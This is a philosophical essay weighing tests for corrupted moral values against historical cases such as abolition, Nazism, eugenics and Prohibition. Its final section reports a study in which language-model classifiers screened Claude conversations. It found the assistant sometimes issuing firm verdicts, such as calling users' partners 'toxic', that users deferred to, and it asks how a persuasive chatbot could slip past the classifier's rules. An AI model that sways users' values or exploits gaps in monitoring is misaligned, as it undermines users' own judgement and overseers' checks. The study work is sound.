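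Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, objects that philosophers have spent too long asking whether moral facts are relevant to an explanation, when a realist who argues from explanation has to show that they belong in the best one. He judges explanations by how many different things they account for and how few assumptions they need. He finds it a bit of a joke to say that Hitler did what he did because he was depraved, since this repeats what we wanted explained, and an account of Hitler's psychology tells us more. Historians usually explain the end of segregation in the United States by factors that don't require segregation to have been wrong: the movement of Black southerners to northern districts where they could vote, the frustration of Black veterans, and the Cold War, in which segregation embarrassed the government abroad.

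Leiter makes a similar reply to Cohen. We can define a person's interests as what he would want under suitable conditions, without saying that anyone ought to respect those interests. Enslaved people's interests then explain why they ran away and rebelled, and calling slavery unjust adds nothing to the explanation.

Sturgeon would answer that this misunderstands what injustice is. He might say that crushing people's interests in this way simply is injustice, just as water is H2O, so a historian who mentions one has already mentioned the other. That may be right, but no historical evidence could settle it, because the tester would see the same escapes and revolts either way.

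Ordinary people's opinions don't settle the question either. Lewry and Lombrozo, in *Ethical Explanations*, asked 220 American adults to rate explanations of one of four social changes, including the abolition of slavery and votes for women. On a scale from 1 to 7, explanations such as "because slavery is morally wrong" scored 3.9 on average, higher than circular explanations (2.7) but lower than those that cited historical events. People who believed in objective moral truths or in moral progress tended to rate the moral explanations higher, though the correlations were weak. The ratings seem partly to reflect people's existing belief in moral realism, so they are poor evidence for it.

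Even if Cohen is right, a test based on his idea gives the wrong result for the Cultural Revolution, because injustice can make people angry without giving them better values. If the party officials' privileges that angered some students were unjust, then injustice helped to cause the students' zeal, and they pass the test. Some Nazis would pass too, since many of them hated the Versailles treaty, which the British economist John Maynard Keynes also thought unjust.

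The tester could require a closer match and count a moral fact only if the new belief is about that fact. Slavery's injustice led people to believe that slavery was unjust, whereas officials' privileges led students to believe that it was acceptable to beat a teacher to death. This works only if the tester already knows which of these beliefs is true.

### Is history heading towards the truth?

Michael Huemer, another realist, argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that values all over the world have become more liberal over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that liberal values are correct. He defines liberalism broadly, as an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. In 1300 about 35 in every 100,000 Europeans were murdered each year, compared with about 3 today. Governments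 once routinely tortured suspects. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote. Every country has now outlawed slavery.

Huemer doesn't think that injustice pushes people around like a physical force. He thinks it made abolition predictable:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard it as seriously unjust.
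4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The first step needs the most support. Huemer suggests that in any society a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but not for tolerating atheists. Once most people had accepted his position, a later generation could go further. Huemer expects reformers to win these arguments in the long run because they tend to be more rational than their opponents and to have more influence, often as writers, professors or political leaders.

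Rehren and Blunden argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Germany's turn to Nazism is a problem for Huemer's account of how it does. University students supported Nazism early, and the Nazi student league took over the national student union in July 1931, eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor. Nearly half of Germany's doctors eventually joined the party. These educated and influential people thought they had seen through the errors of their society.

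Huemer's main argument against other explanations is that they would require a huge coincidence. Natural selection is too slow, since racists did not start having fewer children in the 1960s. An economic explanation might account for the end of slavery, but he thinks it would not explain why torture, war and the exclusion of women lost support in the same period.

But one cause can have many effects, and one movement can lead to another. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott, who organised the first American women's rights convention in 1848, had met eight years earlier at an anti-slavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2020) suggests two broader causes. Many people find that liberal values serve their interests, and richer societies are better at suppressing violence, which makes it easier to feel empathy for strangers. Huemer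 had considered a version of the second idea and objected that aristocrats in the past were rich and safe but far from liberal. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that comfort alone makes people liberal, but it is weaker against Cofnas, because those aristocrats lived in violent societies.

Power may explain much of the agreement between countries. Britain pressed many governments to give up the slave trade. If dozens of countries changed their laws partly because one powerful country wanted them to, those changes aren't dozens of independent pieces of evidence that slavery is wrong. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown goes further in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, saying that no country abolished slavery independently of the British Empire's example or force. That claim is too strong, because Vermont banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution, before Britain had a national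 abolition campaign, and enslaved people in Haiti won their own freedom.

### The view from 1942

Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. He may be right on the scale of centuries, but southerners who came to agree with Calhoun in the 1830s moved away from liberalism, as did much of Europe in the 1930s.

An observer in 1942 would have had good reason to think that liberal values were losing. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and only 12 in 1942. Spanish women first voted in a national election in 1933, but by 1939 Franco had ended free elections. Millions were doing forced labour in Germany and the Soviet Union, and the Nazis had begun to murder Europe's Jews. Some people already thought liberal values were losing. In her 1940 bestseller *The Wave of the Future*, the American writer Anne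 Morrow Lindbergh suggested that the dictators had learned to use new forces that the democracies were resisting in vain. She condemned the dictators' crimes but compared them to scum on the wave.

In 1942, an observer who looked back two hundred years might have called the rise of fascism a temporary setback, and he would have been right. But he had to decide that the last twenty years were the exception. A Nazi could have said the same of the century of liberalism before them, and pointed to thousands of years in which people thought conquest was glorious. The direction an observer sees in history depends on how far back he looks, and in 1942 it also depended on who would win the war.

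Someone who applied this test before the turn against slavery would have done worse. IBW21's *American Slavery and the Relentless Unforeseen* describes how plantation slavery spread from the sixteenth century with only sporadic protest from settlers, until opinion began to turn quite suddenly around 1750. A tester who trusted the long-run trend in 1740 would have thought the few Quakers then denouncing slaveholders were moving away from moral truth.

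We may be in a similar position. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that tracks political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. This could be another temporary setback, but a tester can't know that yet.

### Was abolition an accident?

Huemer thinks slavery's injustice made abolition probable. If so, abolition shouldn't have depended much on luck, but Brown thinks it did. He says that recognizing that it is wrong to treat a person as a thing takes no great moral insight, and that many people in eighteenth-century Britain were uneasy about slavery long before they acted against it. He compares them with people today who believe eating meat is cruel but eat it anyway.

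In Brown's account, the American Revolution made this unease a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British answered that Americans owned the plantations. Almost everyone with power in the empire had benefited from keeping quiet about slavery, but after this quarrel people with quite different aims found that opposing it helped them. Quakers could show what made them distinctive, and Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think this made them insincere. He suspects that Britain might still have had an anti-slavery movement if Clarkson had died as a child, though it would have been a different one.

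Brown went further when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice and produces a podcast. He called the changes that ended slavery "very unlikely", given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. Slavery was profitable, and he knew of no slaveholding society that had simply decided to give it up. He also said that nobody can prove or disprove a claim like this. The Haitian Revolution suggests another way slavery could have ended, but Brown thinks it succeeded because of the unusual circumstances of its time.

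In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's work and argues that people shouldn't assume values will keep improving by themselves, because even the abolition of slavery might not have happened. According to the podcast's host, critics have disputed this as much as anything in the book, perhaps because readers find it hard to imagine slavery surviving until today.

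Historians are less surprised. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. But he notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses what activists chose to do with it. If Brown is right, a dozen equally determined activists might have failed in 1750. Neither version requires us to accept Brown's stronger claim that abolition was very unlikely, because even an outcome with a nine in ten chance is not inevitable.

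If abolition was a matter of luck, that doesn't mean slavery was ever acceptable. By about 1800, sailors in the Royal Navy had learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice. Later in the century the navy switched to a less effective lime juice, doctors lost confidence in the remedy, and polar explorers fell ill again. Lemon juice cured scurvy whether or not people were lucky enough to know it. A realist can likewise say that slavery was wrong whether or not people were lucky enough to recognize it. If abolition had been inevitable, that wouldn't prove realism, because economic forces might have made it so.

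Luck is a bigger problem for Huemer's argument. If abolition was very unlikely even though slavery was unjust, the injustice didn't make abolition predictable. Blake has a similar doubt about Cohen's account. He thinks that knowing an institution is unjust hardly helps us predict how long it will last, because people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust arrangement is fair. He adds that much of what was repugnant about American slavery came back under the segregation laws.

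Luck might also make us doubt that people who changed their minds had learned anything, but that depends on whether the luck led them to evidence or gave them the belief without it. An astronomer who sees a comet because the clouds happened to part has still seen it, whereas someone who believes in the comet because of a pill has not. Brown's history seems closer to the astronomer's case, because the quarrel with America gave people a reason to pay attention to slavery, and what they then found out about the slave ships was true.

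Social and psychological accidents shape our moral attitudes. In *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, Leffler (2024) sees this as a serious difficulty, but only for realists who think moral facts are separate from the natural world. If the accidents have no connection with the moral facts, they are unlikely to lead us to moral knowledge, and if they do have one, Leffler doubts that these realists can explain it well. Realists like Sturgeon have an easier time because they think moral facts are facts about things like cruelty and suffering, which people can observe.

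### Checking the facts

A tester can also use just the checkable facts from the informed endorsement test, without guessing what a convert would think if he knew them. Under the simplest rule, a change is corrupt if it relied on false factual claims.

Nazism does badly because it relied on false factual claims. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, one of the main sources for the idea of a Jewish world conspiracy, claimed to record a secret plan. In August 1921 *The Times* of London showed that much of the text was copied from an 1864 French satire that had nothing to do with Jews. Nazis also said that Jews and socialists had betrayed an undefeated army in 1918, but that September the army's own leaders had told the government that it must ask for an armistice at once. Any German could have checked either claim in 1930.

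The beliefs about hidden enemies in the Cultural Revolution were mostly false too, but harder to check at the time. In 1968 the party expelled Liu Shaoqi, until recently China's head of state, as a traitor. In 1980, more than ten years after he died in custody, it admitted that the charges were false. In Inner Mongolia, officials hunted for members of a secret separatist party that did not exist. By the government's later count, more than 16,000 people died. Interrogators tortured suspects until they confessed and named others, so the apparent evidence grew as the hunt went on.

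But Mao was right about some things. He said that some party leaders, including Deng Xiaoping, wanted to take "the capitalist road", and after Mao's death Deng did open the economy to private business. A student who believed in 1966 that Deng would do this was a better forecaster than most foreign experts. She was wrong to believe that such people deserved to be beaten, but historical evidence can't show that belief to be false in the way it can clear Liu of treason.

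Defenders of slavery also relied on claims that people could check. Brown describes an old argument that enslaved Africans were prisoners from just wars, whose captors had spared their lives. By the middle of the eighteenth century many people thought this ridiculous. In the United States, the 1840 census seemed to show that insanity was about ten times as common among Black people in the free states as in the slave states. In 1844 Calhoun, by then secretary of state, told the British government that freedom was bad for Black people. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, found northern towns in the census where the number of insane Black residents was higher than the total number of Black residents. In Worcester, the census-takers had counted the white patients of the state asylum as Black.

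Opponents of women's rights made similar mistakes. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor, warned that studying as hard as men would damage young women's health and leave some of them infertile. A group of women graduates surveyed about 700 others and reported in 1885 that most were in good health. Women with poor health may have been less likely to answer, but the results did not support Clarke's prediction. In 1887 the biologist George Romanes argued that women were less intelligent than men partly because their brains weighed about five ounces less. But elephants have heavier brains than men, so brain weight alone can't establish intelligence or a right to vote.

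So far the check matches the modern verdict. It finds errors behind the two changes that most people condemn, and behind the values that people gave up in the two approved cases. But the approved movements also made mistakes. Abolitionists were wrong about how soon slavery would fade and how cheaply free workers would grow sugar, and most white abolitionists believed that Africans were inferior. Stanton told an audience in 1891 that women had ruled society for thousands of years in prehistory, a claim most anthropologists now reject. Other suffrage campaigners said that women's votes would end war.

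Under the simplest rule, all four changes count as corrupt. The test is right about two of the four, which is no better than flagging every change as corrupt.

A better rule would count only the mistakes that a value depends on. Abolitionists who gave up their false beliefs about sugar would still have had the whippings and the slave ships as reasons to oppose slavery. Stanton could have given up her belief in prehistoric queens and still objected that women had to obey laws they had no part in making. But a Red Guard who hated an old man only because she thought he was a spy would have no reason to hate him once she learned that he was not. The rule would therefore flag her hatred but not the abolitionists' opposition to slavery.

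It is harder to say what a whole movement depended on. In 1924 Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary that he thought the *Protocols* were a forgery but believed in their inner truth. According to John Quincy Adams, the former president, when he confronted Calhoun about errors in the census, Calhoun replied that there were so many that they balanced one another. Both men seem to have used the claim as a convenient argument for something they believed anyway. Abolitionists similarly went on believing that slavery was wrong when Jamaica's sugar exports fell, and most people today think they were right to.

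## Can today's verdicts fairly grade the tests?

Most people today agree with the abolitionists, but most also grew up in countries that the abolitionists helped to shape. They learned at school that slavery was a crime and that women were right to demand the vote. A test of value corruption scores well if its results match these people's opinions, which came partly from the changes it is used to evaluate.

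If Germany had won the Second World War, a tester educated in its schools would grade the same four cases differently today. He would call conversion to Nazism an awakening. He would probably regret votes for women, and he might see little wrong with slavery, since the regime he admires put millions to forced labour. He would agree with us only about the Cultural Revolution, because it was communist. He would therefore reject a test that gave our verdict on all four cases, because he would count three of its answers as wrong.

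### Would we have believed anything?

The same worry applies to any moral judgement about the past. Someone born in imperial China might have thought binding girls' feet made sense, and been as sure of it as we are that it was cruel. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, compares this argument to the sceptic's claim that we know nothing because we can't rule out being brains in vats, and gives two replies to it.

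Sauer first argues that moral change often has a direction. Modern physics grew out of older beliefs whose predictions had failed, and he thinks many moral changes came about in a similar way. So we can ask which arrangement people prefer once they have tried both. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back.

Such cases do exist, however. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. The question would also get bad answers if asked at some times. A German aged forty in 1938 had lived under both a democracy and a dictatorship, and may well have preferred the dictatorship.

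Sauer's second reply deals with part of this. People in the past did not all agree, and anyone who says the American South thought slavery was fine is leaving out the slaves. Freed people in Guadeloupe fought Napoleon's army rather than go back to slavery. Sauer thinks usually only a small elite approved of such practices. That isn't true of Nazism, which millions of ordinary people supported, but he is right that the victims never approved.

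In a victorious Nazi state, most dissenters would be dead or silent, and the lack of dissent would look like agreement. That would give a tester there a reason to distrust his schooling. This reason applies much less to our schooling, because anyone can still read what the planters and the anti-suffragists wrote.

This is a good reason to trust the modern verdict more than his, but it relies on opponents having been able to answer back, which is itself a process test. If we trust the verdicts because they survived open argument, we can't also give a process test much credit for agreeing with them.

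### Starting from what we already believe

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to avoid relying on such verdicts by describing moral progress as learning from experience and solving problems, which doesn't require first saying which values are better. Sauer objects that the officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews were also using experience to solve what they saw as a problem. Jaeggi could answer that they had shut out any experience that counted against their aim. But if her theory did imply that Wannsee was progress, we would reject the theory rather than change our judgement of Wannsee.

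John Rawls, the American political philosopher, made this kind of adjustment into a method he called reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, we begin with our considered judgements, those we make in good conditions for thinking, and look for principles that fit and explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we change whichever we have less reason to keep, and we continue until our principles and judgements agree. Rawls called our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", because even they could change.

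A contented Nazi passes the later endorsement test, so we reject or repair the test. When a test and a verdict conflict, we can also revise the verdict. Someone who finds Nora Ammann's criterion convincing may come to doubt their approval of how the Allies re-educated German children.

Today's verdicts seem to be the only place to start. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves some appeal to human judgement. We are also surer that the murder of the Jews was wrong than we are of any rule about consent or open debate, so it is reasonable to check such rules against verdicts like that one.

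But the Nazi tester can follow the same method and make his own beliefs consistent. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests looking for the point at which two people's reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there. Some of the differences would be factual, such as a belief in a Jewish conspiracy, and we could show that he was wrong about those. Others might be differences in basic moral judgement. Critics of the method imagine someone whose considered judgement is that we ought to kill people at random. Its defenders reply that a scientist who refuses to doubt creationism will also reach bad conclusions, and that this doesn't discredit science. That is a fair defence of the method, but it gives us no argument that someone who favours random killing would have to accept.

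Using considered judgements to grade these particular tests raises another difficulty. Rawls wanted judgements from people who are reasonably well informed, who aren't frightened or upset, and who don't stand to gain or lose by the answer. These conditions are close to the tests of informed endorsement, fair process and lack of self-interest, so selecting our verdicts by them favours those three tests.

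As a partial remedy, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed requiring a theory to have some support besides the judgements it is meant to explain. The self-interest test has some, since the experiment in which students argued over a motorcycle accident suggests that having a stake biases people's judgement. This evidence doesn't depend on any judgement about slavery.

### Seeing the true self in changes we like

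Even if a tester sets today's verdict aside, it may still influence her judgement of whether a change really came from the person. In studies of 130 and 201 people, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's "true self", meaning the deepest and most essential part of him, in behaviour that they thought morally good.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read twelve short descriptions, each about a person who used to do one thing and now does another. Four of these people had changed for the better, for example by starting to treat ethnic minorities with respect. Four had changed for the worse, and four had made a neutral change, such as switching between a Mac and a PC. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self,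 from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or other people, or from neither.

On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the bad ones and 1.5 of the neutral ones. They also rated how true each person now was to his deepest self. On a nine-point scale, people who had changed for the better averaged 6.8 and those who had changed for the worse averaged 5.2.

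In the second study, Lee and Feldman used changes that Americans disagree about. Four went in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and four in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious. Participants rated how much each change was due to the person's true self emerging. Liberals gave the liberal changes 6.1 out of 9 and the conservative changes 4.9. Conservatives gave the conservative changes 6.6 and the liberal ones 5.6. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that even people with a low opinion of humanity tend to think the true self is good, and that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia do so about as much as Americans.

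The descriptions didn't say how the person had changed, so participants seem to have judged by whether they approved of the change. A historian has more evidence, but it is still incomplete, so her approval can affect her judgment too. If she feels that John Newton became his true self when he turned against the slave trade, and that a German schoolteacher lost hers when she became a Nazi, that feeling is weak evidence about how either of them changed. Participants were judging other people, but a convert approves of his new values and may well judge himself in the same way. If so, his sense that those values are authentically his adds little to the fact that he approves of them.

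Approval alone doesn't determine whether people see the true self in a change, since participants also saw it in about half of the bad changes. One safeguard is to hide the content, as Ammann did by making all her examples about jazz. A researcher could describe the upbringings of a Hitler Youth member and a Quaker girl, leaving out what each child learned and any revealing details such as uniforms, and ask strangers which child had more say in their upbringing.

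### How much can four cases show?

A test no better than a coin flip has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four cases right. With ten independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48 per cent.

Ten is not many. Each family of tests has several versions, so it would be easy to list twenty tests. If all twenty gave random answers, the chance of at least one perfect score would be about 72 per cent. Luck is a smaller danger than this suggests, because versions of the same idea tend to give the same answers. Revising a test to fit the cases is a bigger danger. The rule about power over others was narrowed partly to clear women who wanted the vote, so their case isn't evidence for the narrower version.

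More cases would help a great deal:

| Number of cases | Chance that one guessing test gets all of them right | Chance that at least one of ten guessing tests does | Chance that a test which is right 80% of the time does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 48% | 41% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 15% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 4% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 7% |

The last column shows that rejecting a test for one wrong answer would also be a mistake. A test that is right four times in five is fairly good, but it will more often than not get at least one of the four cases wrong.

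The table also assumes that the cases are unrelated, but they are not. The American campaign for women's rights grew partly out of abolition, and Nazism and the Cultural Revolution both had a worshipped leader and a youth movement. A rule that a change is corrupt if it leads teenagers to wear matching armbands would give the right verdict in all four cases, but nobody should use it. Philosophers who write about reflective equilibrium call this sort of pattern an accidental generalisation. Some would remove it by looking at more cases and others by asking whether an independent theory supports it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and either method would exclude the armband rule.

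The most useful new cases are ones that nobody had in mind when building or repairing the tests.

### Eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law allowing the state to sterilise people without their consent, and by 1927 twenty-six American states had passed such laws, according to *Expertise and the “new science” of eugenics*. That year the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* reports that almost 70,000 people were sterilised in the United States, about 20,000 of them in California.

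These laws had respectable supporters. Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era* lists Theodore Roosevelt, the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the national federation of women's clubs among the eugenics movement's backers, though they didn't all want the same measures. *To the Rescue* (1915), a note in a medical journal, praises a rich widow's promise to fund eugenic work that a board under Alexander Graham Bell would supervise. The writer says that "no humanitarian endeavor has ever equalled this work of love."

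The belief to score is that the state may sterilise people against their will for the good of the population. Most people today condemn it. Their verdict partly depends on the verdict on Nazism, because much of the revulsion came after people learned what the Nazis had done in the name of heredity. But the American laws came before the Nazi ones, and many of their supporters were democrats who thought of themselves as kind.

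A process test that looks at individuals misses this change. A doctor who came to support sterilisation after reading books on heredity and going to lectures was directing his own change of mind, and he could have stopped at any time.

Asking whether critics could speak safely doesn't help either. In Britain, left-wing biologists such as Lancelot Hogben and J. B. S. Haldane attacked the eugenicists, and Parliament defeated a sterilisation bill in 1931, as *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* recounts. Catholics and some scientists opposed the American sterilisation laws just as openly, but those laws passed.

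The better version checks whether the people whom a change will hurt can object. Carrie Buck, the young woman in the Virginia case, had a lawyer, a trial and an appeal to the US Supreme Court. But her lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses for her. According to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, a sociologist and a nurse examined her baby, Vivian, and called her "below average" and "not quite normal", and the judge relied on this. Vivian later made the honour roll. A tester will flag the change correctly by looking at what happened in the courtroom, but not by checking only that Buck had a hearing.

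In the earlier cases, these two ways of testing a whole society gave much the same answers. They give different answers for eugenics, which shows that protecting critics isn't enough if the victims can't be heard.

The later-endorsement test produces another miss, because Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell*, told a friend that writing it made him feel close to the first principle of real reform. The prior-endorsement test probably flags the change, as it does most conversions.

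Informed endorsement gives a less clear answer. The campaigners' genetics was poor. In 1917 the British geneticist R. C. Punnett assumed, as many then did, that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness, so that most carriers were healthy. On that assumption, if one person in a hundred had the condition and none of them had children, it would still take 22 generations to reduce the figure to one in a thousand. A supporter who understood this might have stopped supporting the campaign, but some geneticists took it as a reason to look for the healthy carriers too. Eugenicists also argued, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*, that some people's mental state made them unable to bring up children, and better genetics would not have answered that argument.

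The plain self-interest test gives little reason to suspect people who gave money and time to eugenics. The cause may have flattered them, since LibreTexts' *Eugenics in the United States* describes eugenics as a way of preserving and improving the dominant groups. The narrower rule about power flags the change more clearly, because supporters wanted officials to decide whether other people could have children, and hardly any supporters expected to face that decision themselves. The rule reaches the correct verdict without repair, which counts in its favour, though a random guess would have had an even chance of being right.

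Among the realist tests, a check on factual claims flags eugenics, though the same doubt applies about how much its supporters relied on the science. Trusting the direction of history would have been a mistake. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* lists eugenics laws in the United States, Canada, Japan, Scandinavia and much of Latin America, so an observer in the 1930s could have concluded that humanity was converging on forced sterilisation.

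### Prohibition

The United States banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks in January 1920 and lifted the ban in December 1933. For many Protestants, the ban followed a real change of values. An essay in Law & Liberty describes how alcohol itself came to seem evil, so that some churches took wine out of communion, while other Christians fought to keep the older view.

Most people today think Prohibition was a mistake, but few would say its supporters had corrupt values. Many of them wanted to protect women and children from drunken husbands. So a policy can fail badly without corrupt values behind it, and a good test should be able to pass the people who supported it.

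Most of the tests pass Prohibition. Both sides had campaigned openly for decades, and the drinkers and brewers who stood to lose could vote and buy advertisements. The ban applied to everybody, so nobody gained an obvious power over his neighbours. But First Things' *Legislating Morality After Prohibition* notes that the Ku Klux Klan supported it out of hostility to Catholics. The test about power would flag a Klansman who wanted police to raid Catholic immigrants but pass a Methodist who wanted his own town to stop drinking, which seems right.

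Checking factual claims is less decisive. Some campaigners promised that Prohibition would empty the jails. *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016) uses data from American cities to model how people learned about Prohibition's harms. It attributes a 15 per cent rise in the homicide rate to enforcement. As cities learned this and enforced the law less strictly, the alcohol market recovered to 60 per cent of its former size. The promise about crime was false, but the campaigners were right that drink ruined many families, and many of them thought that was reason enough for a ban.

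The repeal is harder to score because it may not have been a change of values. García-Jimeno separates people's moral views about alcohol from their beliefs about how enforcement affects crime, and he uses those beliefs to explain the reversal. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had never drunk alcohol and had given money to the campaign for Prohibition, publicly backed repeal in 1932 because he thought the ban had bred contempt for the law. He still thought people should not drink. If a tester counts him as a convert, the prior endorsement test may flag him even though his values hadn't changed.

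We learn little from the endorsement tests about people whose values did change. A woman who had learned to hate drink might still hate it in 1940, and be glad of it, whether or not she thought the law had failed. Trusting the direction of history is no better, since someone who did so would have favoured Prohibition in 1919 and repeal in 1933.

Sauer's question works well for cases like Prohibition. Americans tried both arrangements within fourteen years, most of the same people were alive throughout, and they chose to go back. They could go back because a vote could undo the ban, but a woman whom the state of Virginia had sterilised could not try the alternative.

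### Farm animals

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. Some people have come to believe that the way we treat these animals is a serious wrong. Others think those people are sentimental, so there is no settled verdict to check a test against. In September 2022 Swiss voters rejected a ban on intensive livestock farming by 63 per cent to 37, a slightly narrower margin than the one by which Swiss men refused women the vote in 1959. The similarity does not show that the 2022 voters were wrong, because many proposals that lose by such margins deserve to lose.

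Anna and Beat are two hypothetical voters. Anna, a butcher's daughter, spent two years reading about pig farms and visiting them, then voted for the ban. Beat had been a vegetarian for twenty years, but long arguments with a neighbour who keeps cattle persuaded him that animals matter much less than people, and he voted against it.

Anna's and Beat's earlier selves would have disapproved of their new views, so the prior endorsement test flags both changes. Both are happy with their views now, so the later endorsement test passes both. It is harder to say what they would think if they knew more. Anna has seen the farms, but so have pig farmers. Each of them heard the other side and could have stopped, and farmers and campaigners can both argue their case in public, so most process tests pass both changes too. The animals can't object, so if animals count, a test that requires everyone affected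 to take part would fail both changes, and a test that requires those who will be hurt to be able to object would fail only Beat's.

The self-interest test separates them more clearly. Anna now pays more for her food and quarrels with her father, while Beat can eat what he likes. The psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show animals moral concern. This is some reason to suspect Beat, though he may still be right.

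The rule about power over others could settle more, since farmers have almost complete power over their pigs. It flags Beat if pigs count as "others", but Anna and Beat disagree about whether they do.

A realist tester has no agreed moral truth to compare today's verdicts with. She could check the factual claims and would find good evidence that pigs feel pain, but Beat accepts that they do. The historical trend depends on where she looks. The European Union has banned barren battery cages for hens, but the world produces about five times as much meat as in 1961.

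So most versions of the test either pass both people or flag both, even though the two can't both be right about pigs. If the tester then asks which of them has become more truly himself or herself, the answer will probably depend on whether the tester eats meat.

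## What happens when an AI system applies such tests?

Anna and Beat could each ask a chatbot whether they are right about pigs. The answer might change their minds, and the chatbot might give similar answers to millions of other people that week. Companies that run chatbots therefore face a practical version of Wei Dai's problem, and researchers have started to look for corrupted values in real conversations.

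### One and a half million conversations

Mrinank Sharma of the AI company Anthropic and three co-authors had AI systems apply such tests in *Who's in Charge?*, dated January 2026. They sampled about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They used language models instead of human readers to protect users' privacy. A cheap model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,000.

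Sharma and his co-authors call a value judgement distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, meaning the deep principles that guide someone across many situations. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an assistant and, under pressure she doesn't notice, comes to think that economic needs should come first. The same pressure in the opposite direction would also count, so the definition favours neither conservation nor economic needs.

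A transcript seldom shows a person's deeper values, so the main measure is the potential for distortion, which exists when users let the assistant make their moral judgements for them. It is mild when someone asks once whether it was rude to stop answering a date's messages and gets a firm yes, and severe when someone asks more than forty times whether she is a good person.

Severe cases of this kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 such cases daily. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and the users accepted this.

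In a separate sample that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more careful answers. Still, asking users right after a conversation whether they are happy with it is a later endorsement test with almost no delay. A company that trained its assistant to win such approval might encourage the behaviour that worries Sharma and his co-authors.

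Anthropic's preference models predict which answers people will prefer and help to train assistants. Picking the answers that one of these models scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. This training signal was therefore less of a problem than raw approval, but it didn't solve the problem.

### Converts with no regrets

The study also looked for users whose value judgements Claude had actually distorted, and found none among the 1.5 million conversations. Such cases are very hard to find under the study's rule, which requires that a user adopt a value because of Claude and then, in the same conversation, express regret or discomfort about Claude's influence. The instructions to the classifier, the model that rates the conversations, exempt "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects and "feels the new view authentically represents their values". They also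 count it as a good sign if the user pushes back before agreeing, or feels clarity or relief.

Imagine that a Hamburg bank clerk in 1931 argues with an eloquent Nazi chatbot. He raises objections for several weeks, thinks about the replies and agrees. He feels relieved, says that he has made up his own mind and never regrets it. The rule counts his conversion as learning, so it fails to identify it as corruption.

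The study also has a separate rule for false beliefs about facts, which doesn't require regret and would cover some Nazis. It would apply if the chatbot had convinced the clerk that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* were genuine. But the model that rates conversations is instructed to go by current expert consensus, and in Germany a few years later the official experts included professors of racial science. The clerk could also come to believe that he owed nothing to Jews without making a factual mistake. And if he already despised them, a chatbot that mainly agreed with him would not count as distorting his values.

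Thomas Clarkson would pass under the same rule. In 1785, before he campaigned against slavery, he entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it is right to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, and he won it. Riding to London afterwards, he tried and failed to persuade himself that what he had written was untrue, and sat down miserably by the roadside. If a chatbot had supplied his reading, the classifier would have detected distress instead of relief, but the rule would not have flagged him because he never disowned his new view.

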